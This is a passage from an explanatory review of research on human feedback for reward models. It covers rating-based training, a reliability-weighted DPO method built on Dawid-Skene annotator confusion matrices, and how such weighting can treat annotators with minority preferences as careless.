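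With simulated ratings and comparisons, agents trained with R4 learned faster in three of six tasks than those trained with three comparison methods and the earlier rating method, and reached higher final rewards in four. Each method received the same number of judgements, so a person making the comparisons would have had to watch twice as many clips. But the simulated feedback had no noise, and ratings should do better without noise because each one records more than a choice between two clips. R4 also chose clips and timed its requests differently from the other methods, although it did about as well without those additions in two of three tasks.

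Eight people then rated clips of simulated robots, giving 100 ratings per task. They chose their own number of rating levels, from 4 to 12. R4 beat the earlier rating method on both tasks, and participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody made comparisons, so this part of the study doesn't test whether ratings beat them. The researchers trained separate reward models for each participant, so no model combined ratings from lenient and harsh raters. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. The researchers think this reflects preferences that the true reward leaves out, but it could equally be random error, and only a repeat test could distinguish the two.

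A developer with many raters can avoid differences in how they use the scale by using only the order within each person's ratings. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* describes a reward model trained this way, on pairs drawn only from the five research hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. Leaving out tied pairs raised accuracy, but the best model still predicted only about 61% of held-out choices. Removing differences in scale use doesn't remove noise or real disagreements between scientists.

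### Estimating who is reliable

When several people judge each pair, a developer can also estimate which annotators are reliable and give their votes more weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of how often they give each response when the true preference is A, a tie or B. An annotator who tends to avoid commitment might have this one:

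| True preference | Says A | Says tie | Says B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tie | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Their reliability score is the average of the three figures for correct responses, here 0.6. Nobody knows the true preferences, so the software uses its current confusion matrices to calculate how likely each preference is to be the true one for each pair, then uses those probabilities to update the matrices. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published this approach in 1979.

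The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose, ignoring ties, that one annotator with 90% accuracy chooses A and two with 60% accuracy each choose B. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the software calculates an 80% chance that A is better.

Huang and colleagues then drop the pairs that the software classifies as ties and give the others more weight when reliable annotators agree. If five annotators are equally reliable and the scaling setting is 1, a pair with a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous pair gets 0.88. Ordinary DPO, which trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers, would give both pairs the same weight.

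They added this method to DPO and two related methods, IPO and SimPO, using two language models and two datasets. Of the 36 benchmark scores, 32 improved and four fell. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO, which was unstable on one of the datasets. With DPO on the MultiPref dataset, one model's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while the other's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method seems to help most when ordinary training is going badly.

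Part of the benefit may come from discarding difficult pairs. The share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter that removed the pairs annotators were least confident about, but it raised DPO's Arena-Hard score to only 45.2%. A closer test would have removed the same number of pairs, choosing those with the most evenly split votes, without estimating annotators' reliability.

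The HelpSteer2 results are also hard to interpret as evidence about annotators, because that dataset doesn't identify them. The researchers instead treated all the judgements listed first as one person's work, all those listed second as another's, and so on. They found differences between the positions, but a position's score may average over many people. MultiPref, with 227 identified annotators, is the better test, but even there the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had judged very few pairs.

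A more basic risk comes from assuming that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but the software still records disagreement with it as error. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones, and the two groups disagree on 40% of pairs. Even if nobody makes a mistake, the minority will match the majority's choices only 60% of the time and will look unreliable.

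Software that rates minority annotators as less accurate gives their votes less weight, even where they outnumber the majority annotators. For example, it might estimate that majority annotators are 95% accurate and minority annotators 60%. If three minority annotators choose the short answer and two majority annotators choose the detailed one, the software will calculate a probability of about 99% that the detailed answer is better. The benchmarks wouldn't reveal the loss, because they score every answer by a single standard and don't measure whether people who like short answers are still satisfied.

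Repeat tests would help distinguish careless annotators from those with minority tastes. A developer could then give less weight to the careless annotators and train a separate reward model for people with minority tastes.
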